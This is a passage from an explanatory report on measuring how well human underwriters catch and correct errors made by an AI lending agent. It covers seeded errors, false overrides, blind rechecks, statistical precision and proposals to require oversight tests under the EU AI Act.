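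The types of error a lender plants matter as much as how the errors look. Suppose it plants 25 errors of each of four types, and underwriters catch 20 of the unpaid leave errors, 15 of the overtime errors, five of the copied debts and none of the false reasons in letters. The overall catch rate is 40%, but it would be 80% if the lender had planted only unpaid leave errors. The US government's audit office, GAO, found a similar weakness in covert tests of airport security. One of the two offices that ran the tests chose its scenarios from a formal risk assessment, while the other relied mostly on professional judgment, so the airport security agency had limited assurance that the second office was testing for the most likely threats.

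Seeded errors may also help reviewers catch more of the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding extra searches with planted targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68% to about 76%, with no significant rise in false alarms.

However, when students were looking for two different letters and the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked sooner at letters resembling the one planted most often but didn't look at more letters, which may explain the result. An underwriter who keeps meeting planted income errors may similarly check income first without checking debts any more carefully. Becker and colleagues also planted far more targets than would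 be practical for a lender. In their first experiment, they added 50 planted searches to 250 real ones. At that rate, the lender would have to add 2,000 files to its 10,000, which would take 200 hours to review.

In other experiments, showing people more targets raised both detection and false alarms. Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of work. In one, two people searched each image separately and a third settled disagreements, as in an Australian breast screening service. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to searching images with planted targets. People found more of the real targets with the second method but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with targets from those without. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*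 describes earlier tests of seven remedies, including slower responses and paired searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and these also raised false alarms.

More false alarms could cancel the benefit for a lender. If seeded errors raised the detection rate from 40% to 50% and the false override rate from 1% to 1.5%, reviewers would catch 30 more of the 300 errors but wrongly override about 48 more correct decisions. The lender would have about 296 wrong decisions instead of 277, even though its test results would look better.

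### Rechecking decisions

Seeded errors measure how often reviewers catch errors. To measure false overrides, the lender can have a second underwriter recheck every decision the first one changed. In the original example, the first underwriter changed 217 decisions, 120 rightly and 97 wrongly, so rechecking them takes about 22 hours. The second underwriter shouldn't know which answer was the agent's.

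This check also shows whether review helps. Files the reviewer left alone would have had the same result without her, so the lender only has to compare the number of good changes with the number of bad ones. But it needs many files to be confident. Even if each change were as likely to be wrong as right, there would be about a 1 in 15 chance that at least 120 of 217 changes were right.

If the second underwriter does this recheck before the letters go out, she can also prevent some of the errors. If she keeps 90% of the good changes and reverses 80% of the bad ones, the lender would make about 211 wrong decisions instead of 277, with 22 extra hours of work. The recheck must not become a penalty for disagreeing with the agent, though.

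To measure how many errors reviewers missed, the lender needs the blind recheck of randomly chosen files described earlier, because rechecking only the changed files can't show this. The blind recheck is expensive because it needs a large sample. A sample of 300 files would contain only about nine of the agent's errors, too few to estimate a detection rate. The recheck is still necessary because it can reveal types of error that nobody thought to plant.

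Chen and Howe cite research in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, though Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on paired searchers as mixed. The lender shouldn't treat agreement between two underwriters as proof that a file is correct, especially if the same manager trained them both.

### Finding out why reviewers miss errors

A detection rate of 40% doesn't show what to fix. The lender can learn more if underwriters record their own income figure and decision before the software shows them the agent's. Suppose they do this on 100 files with seeded errors. They get 65 right on their own, but keep the right answer in only 40 after seeing the agent's. The 35 files they got wrong on their own suggest poor training or missing documents. The 25 where they abandoned a right answer suggest automation bias, which more training on lending policy would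 do little to reduce.

The lender can also compare detection rates with the time spent on each file. If underwriters catch half of the seeded errors when they take more than four minutes and almost none when they take less than one, the lender has a reason to shorten the queue. However, people spend longer on files that already look odd, so the extra time may not be what caused the higher detection rate.

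The length of a review can show that it was too short to include certain checks, but not that it was done well. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that airport screeners often take only about six seconds to search an image. That may be enough for a nearly empty tray, but even a skilled underwriter can't open three payslips and work out an income in six seconds.

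The lender can also check overrides against repayment records, but only for loans that underwriters approved. For refusals, it has to rely on rechecked files, complaints and appeals.

Reviewers also benefit from feedback on their past decisions. Biermann, Horton and Walter found in a 2022 experiment that explaining a biased algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions on average, while feedback improved both. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) concludes that detecting bad advice and correcting it are separate skills, and expects feedback to work best where the algorithm, the task and the reviewer stay the same. A lender whose vendor changes the language model every few months would have to restart the feedback process after each change.

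### How precise the answer is

If underwriters catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, their true detection rate is probably between 30% and 50%, which is too wide a range to show whether review helps. If the agent gets 300 of 10,000 applications wrong and underwriters wrongly override 1% of its correct decisions, review would leave 247 wrong decisions at a 50% detection rate and 307 at 30%, which is more than the agent made by itself. If underwriters caught 40% of 400 seeded errors, the range would narrow to about 35% to 45%, or between 262 and 292 wrong decisions, and the lender could be fairly confident that review reduces wrong decisions.

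Uncertainty about false overrides can matter more, because the rate applies to nearly all files. If the lender rechecks 1,000 correct recommendations and finds that reviewers wrongly overrode ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over 9,700 correct recommendations, that range means between about 50 and 175 new errors.

The results are even less informative about individual underwriters. If seven of them share the 100 seeded errors, each gets about 14. An underwriter who catches six could have a true catch rate from about 18% to 71%. A lender that copied the airports and sent everyone who scored below 50% for more training would be selecting people partly by luck, unless it first collected results over a year or more.

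### A proposal to require the tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. While the act was still a draft, Johannes Walter of ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, proposed mandatory tests of human oversight for every high-risk use of AI, as part of the assessment that a system must pass under the act. The tests would show whether people can judge the quality of the system's advice and overrule it when they should. In the simplest version, testers would compare the results under human oversight with the results if nobody had intervened. Where possible, they would also try giving the reviewers feedback.

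Walter wanted the law to limit or prohibit reliance on human oversight that failed to prevent harm, made it worse or introduced new bias. He argued that the result of oversight depends on the task, the system and the people, and disagreed with Ben Green's view that people can't oversee algorithms at all. He cited a study of a system in use, where staff overruled many of an algorithm's mistaken recommendations.

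An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine called for stricter testing of human oversight through randomized controlled trials. Under the proposal, a firm could not use a system in its current form if its human overseers failed to prevent its biases.

A trial would need about 83,000 applications with review and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2.77%, the gain from reviewing every file in the original example. For the escalation example, in which the rate falls to 1.92%, it would need about 3,200 in each group. A trial would also leave one group of applicants with no reviewer, and in the EU any refusals in that group would count as solely automated. Walter's simpler comparison avoids both problems, because the lender can record what the agent recommended, let the underwriter decide every case, and recheck the files on which they differed.

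Another difficulty with the proposal is that the provider usually assesses the system before sale, but the reviewers work for the lender. A provider could show that its own trained testers catch 70% of seeded errors when they have six minutes per file. That result would be poor evidence of how many errors reviewers catch at a lender that allows half a minute. Any such test would have to take place at the lender, with its usual staff and queue, and the lender would need to repeat it when the agent or the workload changed.

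### What the rates leave out

These calculations all treat the lender's policy as the right answer. If the policy counted unpaid leave against applicants, the agent's refusal would be correct, and an underwriter who granted the loan because she thought the refusal unfair would raise the false override rate. Her objection might be very valuable, but it would count as a mistake unless the lender recorded her reasons and someone senior read them.

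The error rates also don't measure whether the applicant was heard. Suppose the woman with the low payslip really couldn't afford the loan. An underwriter phones her, listens to her account of the unpaid leave, agrees that her usual income is $5,200, and explains that her debts are still too high. The call doesn't change the decision, so it doesn't affect any error rate, but the applicant has had a chance to make her case and knows what would have to change.

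A rate also can't account for the argument about responsibility described earlier. One of the graders in the study by Faas and colleagues felt an obligation to the students and said that "somebody should be responsible for the grade". An executive at MongoDB similarly argues in The Business Times that a bank may need to keep a human checkpoint for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, as long as the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

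This complicates Walter's rule that firms shouldn't rely on oversight that fails its test. A lender whose underwriters catch few errors should stop relying on them for that purpose and spend the money on better tests or triggers. But it may still owe a refused applicant a conversation with someone who can reopen her case. If 5% of 4,000 refused applicants asked for a 15-minute call, the calls would take 50 hours.
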